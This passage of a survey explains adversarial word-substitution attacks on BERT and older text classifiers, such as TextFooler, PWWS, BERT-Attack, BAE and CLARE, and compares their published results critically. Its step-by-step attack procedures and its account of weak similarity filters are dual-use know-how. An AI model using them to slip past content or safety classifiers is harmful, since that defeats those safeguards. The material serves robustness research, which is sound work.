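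I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)].

In an invented example, a two-label classifier calls a film review negative with a confidence of 0.92. Deleting "dull" lowers the confidence to 0.60, so "dull" scores 0.92 − 0.60 = 0.32. Deleting "terrible" instead lowers it to 0.30, which flips the prediction. The score then also counts the rise in confidence in "positive", from 0.08 to 0.70, so "terrible" scores 0.62 + 0.62 = 1.24.

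The added term can change the ranking of the words only when there are three or more labels. With two labels, a deletion that flips the prediction always lowers the model's confidence in the original label more than one that doesn't. Starting from 0.92, the drop must exceed 0.42 to flip the prediction, so "terrible" would come first even without the term. With three labels, suppose an NLI model gives entailment 0.60, neutral 0.30 and contradiction 0.10. Deleting "beach" changes these to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, which leaves the prediction at entailment and gives "beach" a score of 0.20. Deleting "child" changes them to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, which flips the prediction to neutral and gives "child" a score of 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35. TextFooler therefore starts with "child", although deleting "beach" lowers confidence in entailment more.

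The program ranks the words only once and scores each one separately, so the ranking can be wrong. In a review that complains of "terrible acting, terrible plot", deleting one "terrible" leaves the other in place, so both may get low scores even if together they decide the label.

### Choosing the replacements

After the ranking, TextFooler discards common function words such as "the", "when" and "none". The list that TextAttack copied from the released program also contains "not", "no" and "never", so the attack cannot reverse a sentence by editing its negation. It then goes through the remaining words from the most to the least important:

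1. It collects up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours in the adjusted vectors, all with a cosine of at least 0.7.
2. It keeps those with the same part of speech as the original word.
3. It puts each one into the text and keeps it if the similarity score between the new text and the current text exceeds a threshold.
4. It queries the victim model with every version that is left. If any of them changes the prediction, it returns the one most similar to the original text and stops.
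5. If none does, it keeps the replacement that lowers the model's confidence in the correct label most, and moves on to the next word. The attack fails when the words run out.

In the invented review, three candidates for "terrible" might lower the confidence from 0.92 to 0.81, 0.74 and 0.66. TextFooler keeps the one that gives 0.66 and moves on to "dull". If two candidates for "dull" lower the confidence to 0.45 and 0.38, both flip the label, and TextFooler picks the text more similar to the original, even if that is the one at 0.45. Many of its adversarial examples should therefore lie just past the point where the prediction changes.

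TextFooler tests only a tiny fraction of the possible altered versions of a text. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) counts (T + 1)^W − 1 such versions for a text with W words and T possible replacements for each. For 20 words and 50 replacements per word, that is about 10³⁴. TextFooler needs 20 queries to rank the words of such a text and at most 1,000 to test replacements.

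TextFooler's released program differs from the published description. According to the code notes in TextAttack, the program accepts neighbours with a cosine similarity of 0.5 rather than 0.7, and it lets a noun replace a verb. It also computes sentence similarity as one minus the angle between the two sentence vectors in radians, without the usual division by π. This omission makes the filter much stricter. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepts angles up to about 29 degrees instead of 90.

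However, the filter compares each new version with the current text rather than the original, so a series of small changes can add up to a large one. TextAttack's version also skips the check for texts under 15 words, which would exempt most of the sentences the attack edits in NLI.

### Results on BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 random test inputs per dataset. The table gives their results for BERT, with accuracies and modification rates in percent. Fake News is a set of articles that the classifier labels real or fake. For the two NLI sets, SNLI and MNLI, the word counts refer to the second sentence. TextAttack's version of the attack edits only that sentence.

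| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | After-attack accuracy | Modification rate | Similarity score | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews, one sentence) | 20 | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7 | 0.65 | 166 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 215 | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 0.86 | 1,134 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 152 | 97.0 | 6.6 | 13.9 | 0.74 | 827 |
| AG News (topics) | 43 | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0 | 0.57 | 357 |
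| Fake News | 885 | 97.8 | 19.3 | 11.7 | 0.76 | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4 | 4.0 | 18.5 | 0.45 | 60 |
| MNLI | 11 | 85.1 | 9.6 | 15.2 | 0.57 | 78 |

At these rates, the attack changes three or four words in a one-sentence film review, about thirteen in an IMDB review and one or two in an SNLI sentence. Jin and colleagues claim in their introduction that it brings almost every model below 10% accuracy while changing less than 20% of the words. But BERT's accuracy stays above 10% on four of the seven datasets, and the attack changes 22% of the words on AG News.

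BERT is still harder to attack than the older networks. On IMDB, the accuracy of the convolutional network WordCNN fell from 89.2% to 0.0% after changes to only 3.5% of the words, and that of the recurrent network WordLSTM fell from 89.8% to 0.3%. After-attack accuracy was high on Fake News because the attack easily made real articles pass for fake but seldom made fake ones pass for real.

Jin and colleagues fitted a straight line to the average similarity score and modification rate of each model and dataset. The modification rate explained 94% of the variation in similarity for classification and 97% for NLI. The average similarity scores therefore mostly reflect how many words changed, and are little help in judging whether the replacements were good synonyms.

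Removing the similarity filter made the attack somewhat stronger. BERT's after-attack accuracy on MR fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, and the average similarity fell from 0.65 to 0.58. In the review phrase "their computer animated faces are very expressive", the attack replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the filter was on and with "diction" when it was off. The filter made almost no difference on SNLI, where after-attack accuracy was 4.0% with it and 3.6% without. Jin and colleagues suggest that the encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in short sentences. If their program, like TextAttack's version, doesn't apply the filter to texts of fewer than 15 words, the filter seldom ran on SNLI.

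### The genetic attack and the word-saliency attack

Jin and colleagues compare TextFooler with the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. They report that, on an IMDB model, TextFooler had a success rate of 99.7% and changed 5.1% of the words, while the genetic attack had a success rate of 97.0% and changed 14.7%. On SNLI, the success rates were 95.8% for TextFooler and 70.0% for the genetic attack.

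The figures for the genetic attack are the same as those in Alzantot and colleagues' paper, which tested it under different conditions. Alzantot and colleagues cut the reviews to 100 words and let the attack change at most 20% of them. On NLI, their attack had to turn entailment into contradiction or the reverse, while TextFooler may produce any wrong label. Yoo and colleagues point out that the filters also differed, since Alzantot and colleagues filtered candidates with a language model and Jin and colleagues used a sentence encoder. Because of these differences, the comparison can't show which search is better.

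Alzantot and colleagues tested their genetic search more fairly by comparing it with a baseline that applied the same word replacements one after another to a single text, without keeping a population or combining its members. The baseline succeeded on only 52% of reviews and changed 19% of the words, and the full search did much better on both measures. The genetic search combines two edited versions by taking each word at random from one or the other, so useful replacements found separately can end up in the same text. It took an average of 43.5 seconds per successful attack on one graphics card.

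A 2019 attack known as PWWS, for probability weighted word saliency, is closer to TextFooler. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, take synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations. They measure a word's saliency S by replacing it with an "unknown" token, which has much the same effect as TextFooler's deletion. But they also find the synonym that lowers the model's confidence most before they decide the order. If ΔP is the confidence lost to that synonym, the word's priority is

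H = softmax(S) × ΔP,

where the softmax runs over all the words in the text.

Suppose "acting" has a saliency of 0.32 and its best synonym lowers the confidence by 0.05, while "plot" has a saliency of 0.10 and its best synonym lowers the confidence by 0.20. TextFooler would start with "acting". PWWS would start with "plot", because its softmax gives "acting" only e^0.22 ≈ 1.25 times the weight of "plot", while the synonym for "plot" has four times the effect. Saliencies within one text can differ by at most 1, so no word's weight can exceed another's by more than a factor of e, about 2.7. The order in PWWS therefore depends mainly on how much each word's best synonym lowers the confidence.

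On IMDB, PWWS cut the accuracy of a convolutional network from 86.55% to 5.50% while replacing 3.81% of the words. It was much less effective on other datasets, where two networks trained on AG News kept about 56% accuracy and two trained on Yahoo questions with ten topics kept 53% and 58%. TextFooler reduced a convolutional network's accuracy on AG News to 1.5%, but the two attacks were tested on different networks and used different sources of synonyms.

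Some of the success of PWWS comes from replacements that are not synonyms. The program replaces a name with the most frequent name of the same type that does not occur in texts with the correct label, and it evidently treats numbers the same way. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a negative film review contains the rating "1/10". The program replaces this with "7", and the classifier then classifies the review as positive. The rest of the text is still hostile, but a human reader would also take the new rating as evidence of a better opinion.

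Yoo and colleagues compared the searches using the same synonyms and filters for each. The table gives the success rates for BERT with the adjusted word vectors, in percent, and the average number of queries per successful attack, in brackets. Deletion ranking is TextFooler's method. Plain greedy search tests every possible replacement in the text before each change, and beam search does the same but keeps the best eight versions instead of one.

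| Search method | MR | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 17.6 (12) | 29.9 (61) |
| Deletion ranking | 17.0 (29) | 33.7 (189) |
| PWWS ranking | 21.0 (41) | 35.3 (259) |
| Plain greedy search | 20.6 (35) | 39.5 (810) |
| Genetic search | 21.8 (516) | 37.6 (5,098) |
| Beam search | 21.8 (175) | 42.7 (5,546) |

Under equal conditions, the genetic search found more adversarial examples than TextFooler's deletion ranking in 14 of the 15 combinations of model, dataset and synonym source that Yoo and colleagues tried. Jin and colleagues' comparison suggests the opposite. But the genetic search needs far more queries than TextFooler, and beam search usually does at least as well as the genetic search with fewer queries. TextFooler's advantage is speed, especially on long texts, because the number of queries its ranking needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the number for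 greedy and beam search grows with the square of the length.

The choice of filter matters much more than the choice of search. Yoo and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the original word and its replacement, and a sentence similarity score of at least 0.9. With these limits, deletion ranking succeeded on 17.0% of the MR reviews, while TextFooler's own results on MR correspond to a success rate of 86.6%. Most of TextFooler's success depends on replacements that a stricter definition of a synonym would exclude.

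### Does the classifier rely on a few words?

To test the ranking, Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random. BERT's accuracy after the attack was 68.3% on MR with random words, compared with 11.5% when the attack replaced the most important words. The corresponding figures were 80.8% and 12.5% on AG News, and 59.2% and 4.0% on SNLI. Of the MR reviews that BERT had originally classified correctly, replacing random words fooled it on 21%, and replacing the most important words fooled it on 87%. The predictions therefore depend heavily on a few words in each text.

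Yet an attack can often succeed without a good ranking, which mainly reduces the number of words it has to change. In Yoo and colleagues' experiment, random order did about as well as deletion ranking on MR. Their attacks had no cap on the number of words changed, so an attack in random order could continue until it reached the important words, whereas Jin and colleagues made theirs stop at a fixed share. Ren and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they went through the IMDB reviews from the first word to the last and always used the most damaging synonym, the convolutional network's accuracy fell to 10.00%, not far from the 5.50% that PWWS achieved. But this method replaced 15.06% of the words, about four times as many as PWWS.

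The order in which an attack replaces words can also affect its success. On Yelp, with replacements from another dictionary, HowNet, the attack succeeded on 91.9% of reviews with deletion ranking and 72.3% with random order. This may be because each replacement lowers the similarity to the original text, so an attack that replaces unimportant words first can make fewer changes to the important ones.

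An attack may not need to query the victim model during its search. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) tried simple rules that pick near neighbours of words without such queries. The rules had substantial success under strict filters and almost complete success without them, using about a tenth of the queries overall. Berger and colleagues conclude that the usual tests are too easy and the usual filters too strict for research on search methods to mean much. Their result suggests that the model's weak points are not hard to find.

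A classifier can rely on a few words without being faulty, just as a reader who sees "terrible acting" bases the judgement largely on "terrible". The fault is oversensitivity, where the prediction changes because a synonym has replaced a word. The random-word experiment does not separate this fault from reliance on keywords. A classifier that recognised every synonym could still depend on three words in twenty, but TextFooler would fail against it.

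The evidence for reliance on keywords is also weaker for BERT than for older models. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, compared 63 models and found that BERT and related models spread their "attention" over more words, while the others often focus on certain keywords. TextFooler's results on IMDB agree with this, since the attack had to change 6.1% of the words to fool BERT and only 3.5% to fool the convolutional network.

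### Do the examples fool other models?

If an adversarial example made for one model also fools another, an attacker can prepare it on a private copy without querying the real target. Jin and colleagues concluded from their tests that examples made against the most accurate model, BERT, transfer best, but their own figures mostly contradict this. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of four older models on examples made against BERT and on examples made against the other older model for the same task, with lower accuracy meaning better transfer.

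| Model tested | On examples made against BERT | On examples made against the other older model |
|---|---|---|
| WordCNN (IMDB) | 84.1 | 74.9 (WordLSTM) |
| WordLSTM (IMDB) | 85.1 | 84.9 (WordCNN) |
| InferSent (SNLI) | 58.2 | 49.4 (ESIM) |
| ESIM (SNLI) | 54.6 | 62.7 (InferSent) |

BERT's examples transfer better than the older model's only to ESIM. Against WordLSTM, the two sets are practically equal, and in the other two cases the older model's examples are clearly more effective. Yuan and colleagues, who tested PWWS and the genetic attack rather than TextFooler, report that examples made against BERT and its relatives transfer slightly worse than others. In their PWWS results on AG News, though, the BERT family is in the middle. Its examples fooled recurrent networks 35% to 36% of the time, compared with 39% for examples from other recurrent networks and 33% to 34% for examples from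 convolutional networks.

Both studies found that BERT is hard to fool with examples made for other models. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, these examples fooled BERT-family models only 17% to 19% of the time. An attacker who could not query BERT would have achieved very little on IMDB, where Jin and colleagues found that BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the examples made for WordCNN and 87.9% of those made for WordLSTM, close to its 90.9% on unedited reviews.

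Transfer also depends on how much of the text an attack changes. TextFooler stops as soon as the victim's prediction changes, so another model with a slightly different decision boundary may still classify the text correctly. Ren and colleagues found that their PWWS examples, which had few words replaced, transferred slightly worse than other attacks' examples on two of the three other networks they tested. When they made every attack replace 10% of the words, the PWWS examples transferred best. A comparison of source models should therefore hold the number of edits constant, which Jin and colleagues did not do.

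Examples that fool many models can reveal patterns in the training data. Yuan and colleagues derived replacement rules from such examples and found edits to AG News items that fooled all 63 models. One edit changed "cut" to "contract" in an item about NASA's budget. Another item needed two changes, "keep" to "preserve" and "President Bush" to "Chairman Bush". Since networks of very different designs make these errors, they probably all learned the same pattern from the news items, such as a link between "Chairman" and business news. But "Chairman Bush" is not a synonym for "President Bush", so shared errors can come from bad replacements as well as biased data.

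### Errors in the altered texts

Jin and colleagues acknowledge three kinds of error. One is choosing a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, as when "One man shows the ransom money to the other" becomes "One man testify the ransom money to the other". Another is breaking the grammar, as when "A man with headphones is biking" becomes "A man with headphones is motorcycle". They explain that "biking" can be a noun as well as a verb. Their program's rule that lets nouns replace verbs would also allow this change.

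The remaining kind changes content that matters for the task. Suppose the first sentence of an NLI pair is about a kid in a red hat who is running, and the second is "a kid is running". The first entails the second, but replacing "kid" with "girl" in the second makes the correct label neutral, because the kid may be a boy. TextFooler would still count a model's correct answer of "neutral" as a successful attack. The same replacement would not change the correct label of a film review. Such changes may also partly explain why the attacks transfer better on SNLI, since several good models would all switch to the new correct label and be marked wrong.

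Jin and colleagues do not say how often each error occurs, although their human judges gave the altered text the original label in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. Some of the examples they present as successes are doubtful too. In one review, "contrived situations" becomes "engineered circumstances", which loses much of the complaint. In another, the similarity filter lets "melrose place" become "melrose spot", which is no longer the name of the television series. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks*, give a worse example: TextFooler turns "a portrait of grace in this world" into "a spitting of grace in this universe". "Spitting" presumably came from "spitting image", a sense that does not fit here. Maheshwary and colleagues blame the choice of synonyms for single words without regard to the surrounding sentence.

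Synonym attacks also miss errors that only other kinds of edit expose. *AdvExpander* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) inserts phrases instead of replacing words. In one example, BERT correctly classified two questions about vehicle accessories "that most people don't know about" as paraphrases. When AdvExpander added "whom I interviewed" after "most people" in both questions, BERT classified them as non-paraphrases with a confidence of 0.707.

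## Automated attacks that choose words from context: BERT-Attack and CLARE

TextFooler looks up the same neighbours for a word in every context, so it often picks one that suits a different sense. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor". A fixed synonym list may replace "poor" with "broke", because both words can describe a person without money, while a program that uses the rest of the sentence would choose something like "terrible". Fixed lists also lack some words. For example, TextFooler's word vectors do not include "cybersecurity", so the attack cannot replace that word in a news item about the government's cybersecurity chief.

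A masked language model proposes words that suit the sentence, and it does not need a synonym list. But its most likely words may include ones that mean the opposite of the original. In "the food was good", "bad" can replace "good" as naturally as "great" can. An attack that takes its words from a language model therefore needs another way to preserve the meaning.

Three attacks of this kind appeared in 2020. Two of them, BERT-Attack and CLARE, are easy to confuse because *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use*, a list of the attacks in the TextAttack library, cites both as "Li et al., 2020". They come from different groups with different first authors. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) came from Fudan University, and its first author is Linyang Li. The CLARE paper, which Li and colleagues published at a conference in 2021, has Dianqi Li as its first author.

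### How BERT-Attack works

BERT-Attack uses the original pre-trained BERT to find words that fool a fine-tuned BERT classifier. It ranks the words of a text S much as TextFooler does, but replaces each word with a mask instead of deleting it:

I(w) = o_y(S) − o_y(S with w masked),

where o_y is the victim model's raw score for the correct label, before softmax turns the scores into confidences. The attack then works only on a set percentage of the highest-ranked words, which limits how much of the text it can change.

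BERT-Attack gets its candidate replacements from a single pass of BERT over the whole text. At every position, BERT gives a probability to each word in its vocabulary, and the attack takes the K most probable. The text has no masks at this stage, although BERT was trained to fill in blanks. Linyang Li and colleagues give two reasons for this. If the attack masked "cat" in "I like the cat", BERT couldn't tell that the sentence was about a cat, and "dog" would be just as good a guess. When "cat" is visible, BERT uses both the word and its context, so the candidates tend to be closer in meaning. Masking would also require a new pass of BERT for each word.

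BERT-Attack takes an extra step for rare words, because BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and splits any other word into pieces. If a word has t pieces and BERT makes K predictions for each, there are Kᵗ combinations, or 1,000 for three pieces and K = 10. The attack joins each combination into a word and keeps the K with the lowest perplexity as candidates. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities that a language model gives to the tokens, and is usually low for fluent text. When Linyang Li and colleagues made the attack skip split words instead, BERT's after-attack accuracy on Yelp rose from 5.1% to 7.1%.

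Next, the attack discards common function words and, in sentiment analysis, antonyms of the original word. It doesn't filter antonyms in other tasks. This is mostly harmless in topic classification, since stories about rising and falling shares both belong under Business. It is riskier in NLI. In an invented example, replacing "indoors" with "outdoors" in the second sentence can turn an entailment into a contradiction, and the attack would count the model's correct new answer as an error.

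Finally, BERT-Attack tries the candidates one at a time and stops at the first that changes the prediction. If none does, it keeps the one that most lowers the correct label's score and goes on to the next word. TextFooler instead looks for the successful candidate closest to the original, which takes more queries but can give a better match.

Some of the resulting edits are hard to fault. In a hostile review of a BBC adaptation of *Northanger Abbey*, changing "story" to "plot" changed the prediction from negative to positive. Other edits are less natural, such as the one that changed "highly recommend" to "inordinately recommend" in an enthusiastic review, which the classifier then labelled negative. "Inordinately" means "excessively", but no reader would take the review as hostile.

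One NLI example pairs the premise "Some rooms have balconies" with the claim that all of them do, and the dataset labels the pair a contradiction. After the attack changed "some" to "many", the classifier predicted "neutral". Strictly speaking, neither word rules out "all", so "neutral" is a defensible label for both versions.

### BERT-Attack compared with TextFooler

Linyang Li and colleagues attacked fine-tuned BERT on the test samples Jin and colleagues had used. Each table cell gives the BERT-Attack figure first and the TextFooler figure second. Accuracies and modification rates are in percent.

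| Dataset | After-attack accuracy | Modification rate | Queries | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake News | 15.5 / 19.3 | 1.1 / 11.7 | 1,558 / 4,403 | 0.81 / 0.76 |
| Yelp | 5.1 / 6.6 | 4.1 / 12.8 | 273 / 743 | 0.77 / 0.74 |
| IMDB | 11.4 / 13.6 | 4.4 / 6.1 | 454 / 1,134 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| AG News | 10.6 / 12.5 | 15.4 / 22.0 | 213 / 357 | 0.63 / 0.57 |
| SNLI, editing the second sentence | 7.4 / 4.0 | 12.4 / 18.5 | 16 / 60 | 0.40 / 0.45 |
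| SNLI, editing the first sentence | 16.1 / 20.8 | 9.3 / 33.4 | 30 / 142 | 0.55 / 0.54 |
| MNLI, editing the second sentence | 7.9 / 9.6 | 8.8 / 15.2 | 19 / 78 | 0.55 / 0.57 |
| MNLI, editing the first sentence | 11.9 / 25.3 | 7.9 / 26.5 | 44 / 152 | 0.68 / 0.65 |

BERT-Attack fools the model only slightly more often than TextFooler on the four classification datasets, with success rates of 87.5% and 85.0% on IMDB, for example. Its clearer advantage is that it needs fewer edits and queries. In a Fake News article of average length, it changes about ten words, while TextFooler changes about a hundred. It is also faster, taking 16.0 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 42.4 for TextFooler and 2,582 (43 minutes) for the genetic attack.

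Context is less useful in short texts. When the attacks edited the second sentence of SNLI pairs, which averages eight words, TextFooler fooled BERT more often than BERT-Attack did and had a higher similarity score. Linyang Li and colleagues acknowledge that replacements chosen from context make less sense in very short sequences, and they suggest combining their method with synonym lists.

BERT-Attack can also be weaker than TextFooler against an older model. It reduced a recurrent network's accuracy on IMDB from 89.8% to 10.2%, while TextFooler reduced it to 0.3%. BERT-Attack's limit on edits may explain the difference, since it changed only 2.7% of the words, compared with 5.1% for TextFooler.

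The order of the edits also matters. On MNLI, BERT's after-attack accuracy was 7.9% with the usual ranking, 20.2% when the attack chose words at random and 27.2% when it started with the least important words. Even in the last case, the attack had a 68% success rate, so BERT-Attack, like TextFooler, can often work without a good ranking.

It is less certain that the replacements preserve the meaning. When Linyang Li and colleagues raised K, the attack succeeded more often and the average similarity score fell by less than 2%. They took this to mean that even the less probable candidates are reasonable. However, changing one word in a 200-word review has little effect on the similarity score, whether or not the new word is a good synonym. They also acknowledge in their conclusion that some candidates are antonyms or unrelated to the original words.

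### BAE and the effect of inserting words

Garg and Ramakrishnan's BAE attack masks the word it will replace and takes up to 50 candidates from BERT. To avoid changes such as "good" to "bad", it requires a similarity score of at least 0.8 and a new word with the same part of speech. It searches in the same way as TextFooler.

BAE can also insert words. It has four modes: replacing a word (R), inserting one to its left or right (I), either replacing or inserting (R/I), and replacing the word and then inserting another beside it (R+I). On MR, BERT's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 44.1% with R, 32.1% with I, 20.3% with R/I and 19.2% with R+I. TextFooler reduced accuracy to 30.7% in the same tests, so BAE was stronger only in the two modes that allow both replacement and insertion.

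Replacement alone (R) did better than TextFooler in 13 of 14 tests on convolutional and recurrent networks, but in only one of seven tests on BERT. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that words predicted by BERT do little to disturb a classifier that started from the same parameters. However, BERT-Attack also uses BERT against BERT and usually does better than TextFooler, which weakens this explanation.

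One BAE example shows that inserting words can change a classifier's prediction with little change in meaning. BERT correctly classified "This film offers many delights and surprises" as positive. BAE inserted "lovely", "platform" and "pleasant", producing "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", which BERT classified as negative. "Film platform" is awkward, but the other two insertions are praise. TextFooler's version of the same sentence begins "This flick citations disparate revel".

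The 0.8 threshold is weaker than it looks, for reasons that one of BAE's authors explains in a quotation in TextAttack's notes on the attack. Like TextFooler, BAE compares each new text with the previous edited version rather than the original. It also lowers the threshold to 0.1 for texts shorter than 15 words, which lets nearly everything through. On TREC, a set of short questions classified by the type of answer they require, changing half the words means changing only three or four. BAE must therefore have attacked most of those questions with almost no check on meaning.

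### CLARE's three edits

CLARE masks part of the text and fills the gap with a word from a small version of RoBERTa. Dianqi Li and colleagues define three edits, which they illustrate with the item about the cybersecurity chief:

- **Replace** masks one word. For "cybersecurity", the candidates include "security", "surveillance" and "encryption".
- **Insert** adds a mask after a word. Between "cybersecurity" and "chief", the candidates include "technology" and "defense".
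- **Merge** covers two neighbouring words with one mask. "Cybersecurity chief" can become "chief", "consultant" or "secretary".

Merge can delete a word by replacing a pair of adjacent words with one of the two, as when "New York" becomes "York". CLARE uses merge only on noun phrases, and Dianqi Li and colleagues found that this restriction produces fewer grammatical errors.

For each edit, let x̃ be the text x with the mask in place, and let x̃_z be the same text with the word z in the gap. The candidate set is

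Z = {z : p_MLM(z | x̃) > k and sim(x, x̃_z) > ℓ},

where z can be any token in RoBERTa's vocabulary and p_MLM is the probability RoBERTa gives it. The threshold k is there to keep the text fluent, and ℓ is there to preserve its meaning. From this set, CLARE picks the word that leaves the victim model with the lowest confidence in the correct label y. The score of the finished edit a is

s(a) = −p_f(y | a(x)),

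where a(x) is the text after that edit alone and p_f is the victim model's confidence. The best edits therefore have scores closest to zero.

The item about Sprint, a telephone company, shows how the steps fit together. Sprint is in talks with Qualcomm about using "a network the chipmaker is building to deliver live television" to mobile phones. The correct label is Science/Technology. The edits below are the ones CLARE made, but the confidences and the rejected candidates are invented:

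1. The model starts with a confidence of 0.80 in Science/Technology. CLARE masks "live", and RoBERTa offers "digital", "satellite" and "cable". All three pass both thresholds.
2. CLARE queries the model with each version. The confidence falls to 0.74, 0.66 and 0.55, so CLARE keeps "cable", with a score of −0.55.
3. The best insertion after "live" scores −0.70. CLARE allows only one edit per position, so it keeps the replacement.
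4. It does the same at every other position. At "the chipmaker", the best edit merges the two words into "Qualcomm", with a score of −0.62.
5. CLARE applies the edits to the original text in order of score. "Cable" goes first, but 0.55 is still enough for Science/Technology to win. After "Qualcomm", the confidence falls to 0.38 and Business has 0.52, so the attack stops.

If the prediction had not changed, CLARE would have continued down the list until it reached its edit limit. It computes every score on the unedited text, so it can miss words that matter only in combination, as TextFooler can.

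CLARE's final text reads naturally, while in TextFooler's version the chipmaker "is consolidation to doing viva television". But CLARE changed the content by replacing "live" television with "cable" television. The topic label is also debatable, since a deal between two companies could have belonged under Business from the start.

TextFooler and BERT-Attack select a word to attack before searching for a replacement. CLARE, like PWWS, compares finished edits, which takes many more queries. If Replace and Insert each had 20 candidates at all 46 positions of an average AG News item, CLARE would need 1,840 queries before applying its first edit, while BERT-Attack needs 213 for the whole attack. Dianqi Li and colleagues report that CLARE takes about seven seconds per item, but not how many queries it uses.

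### CLARE's results and what each threshold does

Dianqi Li and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 AG News items. In the table, success and modification rates are in percent. They computed perplexity with GPT-2, another language model, and it was 62.8 for the original items. They used a grammar checker to count the errors each attack added per text. The last five rows show CLARE with only one type of edit or without one of its thresholds.

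| Attack | Success rate | Modification rate | Perplexity | Added grammar errors | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.1 | 23.3 | 331.3 | 1.43 | 0.69 |
| TextFooler with a fluency filter | 23.1 | 21.9 | 144.6 | 1.07 | 0.74 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.4 | 7.9 | 90.6 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| CLARE | 79.1 | 6.1 | 86.0 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| Replace only | 66.7 | 7.7 | 85.6 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Insert only | 68.1 | 7.2 | 93.1 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
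| Merge only | 47.2 | 6.2 | 95.3 | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| No similarity threshold | 82.4 | 6.9 | 86.8 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| No language-model threshold | 95.7 | 6.8 | 162.8 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Of the four attacks, CLARE fools the model most often and makes the fewest changes. Crowdworkers preferred its texts to TextFooler's for meaning and fluency. Much of the gain comes from combining types of edit, since no single type succeeds on more than 68.1% of items.

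The second row is the best evidence that fixed synonym lists cause TextFooler's poor sentences. Dianqi Li and colleagues added a filter that kept only the most fluent fifth of TextFooler's candidates, as measured by GPT-2. The success rate fell by more than half, and the perplexity was still well above BERT-Attack's. TextFooler's lists evidently contain few words that both fit the sentence and fool BERT.

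CLARE's two thresholds have very different effects. To test CLARE without the language-model threshold, Dianqi Li and colleagues drew 200 tokens at random from the vocabulary for each gap and kept those that passed the similarity filter. This version fooled BERT on 95.7% of items, with nearly twice the perplexity. BERT can therefore be fooled almost every time if the words need not suit the sentence, and a success rate depends in good part on how strictly the attacker filters them.

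Removing the similarity threshold, by contrast, raised the success rate by only 3.3 points and barely changed the perplexity. The language model already excludes most of the candidates that the similarity filter would reject. But this filter is CLARE's only explicit safeguard against words that fit the sentence but change its meaning, and it seems to exclude few of them.

With Replace alone, CLARE still did slightly better than BERT-Attack (66.7% vs. 63.4%). Dianqi Li and colleagues attribute this to scoring the position and the new word together. But the two attacks also use different language models, and BERT-Attack leaves the original word visible while CLARE masks it, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. The choice of language model mainly affects the number of edits. When CLARE used BERT instead of the small RoBERTa, its success rate was nearly the same (78.4%), but the modification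 rate rose from 6.1% to 8.3%.

CLARE's edits also suggest that many of the topic classifier's predictions on AG News depend on a few characteristic nouns. Nouns account for 64% of CLARE's replacements, and about 48% of its insertions fall within noun phrases.

### Why TextFooler's success rate varies between papers

Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on AG News from 94.2% to 12.5%, a success rate of 86.7%. The CLARE paper reports only 56.1% for TextFooler. The results for BERT-Attack differ similarly, with 88.7% in its own paper and 63.4% in the CLARE paper. Garg and Ramakrishnan also got lower figures for TextFooler than Jin and colleagues did. The table gives TextFooler's success rates against BERT in percent, with average similarity scores in brackets. Where a paper reports accuracies, the success rate is the fall in accuracy divided by the original accuracy.

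| Dataset | Jin and colleagues | Garg and Ramakrishnan | Dianqi Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.6 (0.65) | 64.0 (0.90) | – |
| IMDB | 85.0 (0.86) | 62.4 (0.88) | – |
| Yelp | 93.2 (0.74) | 71.6 (0.83) | 77.0 (0.70) |
| AG News | 86.7 (0.57) | – | 56.1 (0.69) |

Neither the way success rates were calculated nor text length can explain the gap on AG News. Even if the CLARE paper counted successes as a share of all inputs, including those that BERT already got wrong, Jin and colleagues' result would still be 81.7% on that basis. The items average 46 words in one paper and 43 in the other.

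The appendix to the CLARE paper suggests better explanations. Dianqi Li and colleagues applied the same similarity check to every attack, comparing 15-word windows around each edit. TextFooler already had a check of this kind, so the shared check would explain the gap only if its threshold was stricter, and the higher similarity scores on AG News suggest it was. BERT-Attack's modification rate also fell from 15.4% in its own paper to 7.9% in the CLARE paper, which would make sense if the check blocked attacks that needed many edits.

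But the similarity check cannot fully explain the gap, because on Yelp TextFooler's average similarity and success rate were both lower than in Jin and colleagues' tests. Dianqi Li and colleagues also used a different victim model, a BERT they trained themselves, and kept the punctuation that Jin and colleagues removed. Li and colleagues say that removing punctuation makes the victim model vulnerable, but they give no figures. They also tested only texts of up to 100 words, while the Yelp reviews in Jin and colleagues' tests averaged 152. Nobody has changed these settings one at a time, so the share of the gap due to each is unknown.

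On MNLI, an attack's success rate depends heavily on which sentence it edits. TextFooler's success rate is 88.7% when it edits the second sentence and, by Linyang Li and colleagues' figures, 70.3% when it edits the first. In the CLARE paper, where attacks edit the longer sentence and leave alone any word that occurs in both, TextFooler's success rate was 59.8%. The paper applies the same restriction to paraphrase identification, where the two sentences often share most of their words, and TextFooler fooled BERT on only 16.2% of Quora pairs.

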